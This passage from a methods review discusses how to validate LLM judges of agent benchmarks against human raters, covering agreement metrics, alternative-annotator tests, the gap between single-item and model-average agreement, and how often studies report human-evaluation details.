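For each item, H is the average distance between two people's scores, J is the average distance between the judge's score and a person's, and R is the average distance between a random guess and a person's score. The weight w is R − H, or 0 if that is negative. In the paper's example, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. A judge that gives each of the first two items a 4 has an HCA of 0.60, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is human agreement. An HCA above 1 would mean that the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other, which doesn't necessarily mean it is more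 accurate.

### Applying the comparison to agents

In these software engineering data, the raters read a short piece of text or code, with no trajectory to follow and no partner who responds, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to computer-use agents or role-play. The method does carry over, because it needs only several independent ratings of each item. The warning about disputed items applies equally to trajectories.

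Few interactive data sets have enough raters to remove one and pool the rest. SOTOPIA had two workers per episode, whose agreement was only moderate, and removing one leaves only the other's ratings. When raters settle a label by discussion, the removed person may have influenced it. Researchers can avoid this by keeping each rater's verdict from before the discussion.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools and images, comes closer to a suitable design. Three experts independently labeled the same 100 trajectories from five agent set-ups without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts and the judge had the same instructions, success criteria and database records, so differences in evidence could not cause disagreement.

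*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs as few as three human raters and recommends using 50 to 100 items. The test removes one rater at a time and scores both that rater and the judge against the remaining raters, so the judge isn't compared with a larger pool. The judge passes if it is significantly better than at least half of the raters, after an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.

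That test expects the same people to label every item, which is often impractical for long trajectories. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, so agreement with the judge included may fall to 0.56.

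With a standard prompt, LLM judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set (35%). That rose to 95 (47%) when each judge could use its best prompt for each data set. Some of the increase may be luck, since each judge had several chances to pass. On an image data set with known answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations, a random judge began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

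A human reference also describes only the people on that panel. On the summaries Narayanan studied, the judge agreed with experts but not with crowd workers, and the experts couldn't predict the crowd workers' ratings either. Expert and crowd ratings correlated at 0.01 to 0.07, while one crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other crowd workers. An expert would therefore fail the held-out comparison on a crowd panel as badly as the judge. Larger judge models agreed more with the experts but no more with the crowd.

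### Single items and model averages

A judge can be unreliable on single responses and still rank models fairly well. In Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, human raters and three LLM judges scored 300 responses from 25 models on five traits. On single responses, the correlation between human and judge scores ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, which covers caution and refusals. Averaging the scores for each model raised the correlation to 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness.

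Averages agree better because random errors cancel. Let V be the variance of the true differences between models and E the variance of the errors on one response, assumed independent and equally large for people and the judge. With n responses per model, the expected correlation is

r = V / (V + E/n)

If V is 1 and E is 9, the correlation is 0.10 for single responses and 0.57 for averages of 12, the average number of responses per model in this sample.

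Averaging doesn't remove errors that favor the same model every time. Across the 25 models, the judges' average verbosity ratings correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. A judge that reacts this strongly to length will keep overrating the verbosity of a model that writes long but useful answers, however many responses it rates.

Comparisons between judges and people can be uneven for averages too. Contreras estimated from split samples that a second set of human ratings would correlate at about 0.62 with the first for guardedness. The judges' averages over all 2,500 responses reached a similar correlation, 0.63, but they contained less random error because the judges scored 100 responses per model, while people gave each model a median of 37 ratings. A measure with no error would be expected to reach √0.62, or 0.79. The 0.78 on the shared responses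 is close to this, but Contreras chose those responses to cover a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise correlations.

The figures are only a rough guide for agent benchmarks, because the responses came from short chats and 25 models are few. The distinction still matters for agent benchmarks because a leaderboard depends on accurate averages, while a developer who selects successful runs for training, or looks for harmful ones, needs accurate verdicts on single runs.

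### How well studies document their human ratings

Readers often can't check the human side of the comparison. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 papers that used people to evaluate long texts written by AI, all from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked for 20 pieces of information in each paper and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The median paper included seven, and none included all 20.

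| Information about the human evaluation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of rated samples | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |

More than half of the papers therefore have no human agreement figure to compare with a judge's. Some had only one annotator, and a few settled disagreements by discussion, which can make an agreement figure unnecessary. But even among papers with several annotators, only 51% report agreement. The most common panel had three people, one fewer than He and colleagues recommend. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in papers that used people to validate LLM judges, where the human labels matter most.

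The review covers text generation, so the rates for agent benchmarks may differ. Its coding was also imperfect, as the contributors matched the lead researchers' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions in a test that used only five papers. Mei and colleagues give 73% for the same kind of question in the paragraph they offer as a model of good reporting, so even careful researchers can make mistakes in these details.

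### What a validation should report

A study that uses human labels to validate an LLM judge of agents should report:

- who the raters were, how many labeled each run, what instructions and evidence they had, and whether they saw the judge's verdicts;
- every rater's original label, the rule for combining the labels, and how often the raters disagreed;
- the judge's agreement with the pooled label beside that of a held-out person, or the judge's agreement with individuals beside people's agreement with each other, with confidence intervals that allow for several runs of the same task;
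- separate results for clear and disputed runs, with one group of raters choosing the disputed runs and another providing the comparison;
- agreement on single runs and on each agent's average, along with the judge's false positives and false negatives for each agent.

Two separate groups of three require six raters per episode. A SOTOPIA episode took 15 minutes to rate, so rating 100 episodes would take 150 hours in total. With only two raters per episode, it would take 50 hours. A team could still compare the judge with each of the two raters separately, as *EUDAIMONIA* did, but it should not claim that the judge is better than people on disputed episodes.
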